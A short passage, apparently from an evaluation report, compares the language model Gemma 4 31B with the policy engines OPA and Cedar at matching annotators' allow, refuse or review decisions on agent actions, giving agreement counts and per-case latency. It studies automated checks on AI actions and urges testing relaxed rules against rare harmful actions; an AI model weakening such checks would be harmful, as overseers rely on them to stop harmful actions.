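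A language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the annotators' decisions, matching them on 146 cases, and it also allowed nothing they would have stopped. It took an average of 1.34 seconds per case, while OPA and Cedar took less than a hundredth of a second. A company might use such a model to find rules that send too much to review, and leave the final decision to fixed rules. Before relaxing a rule, the company would have to test the new version on harmful actions as well, because the 50 cases that everyone refused are too few to show how often a rare harmful action would get through.
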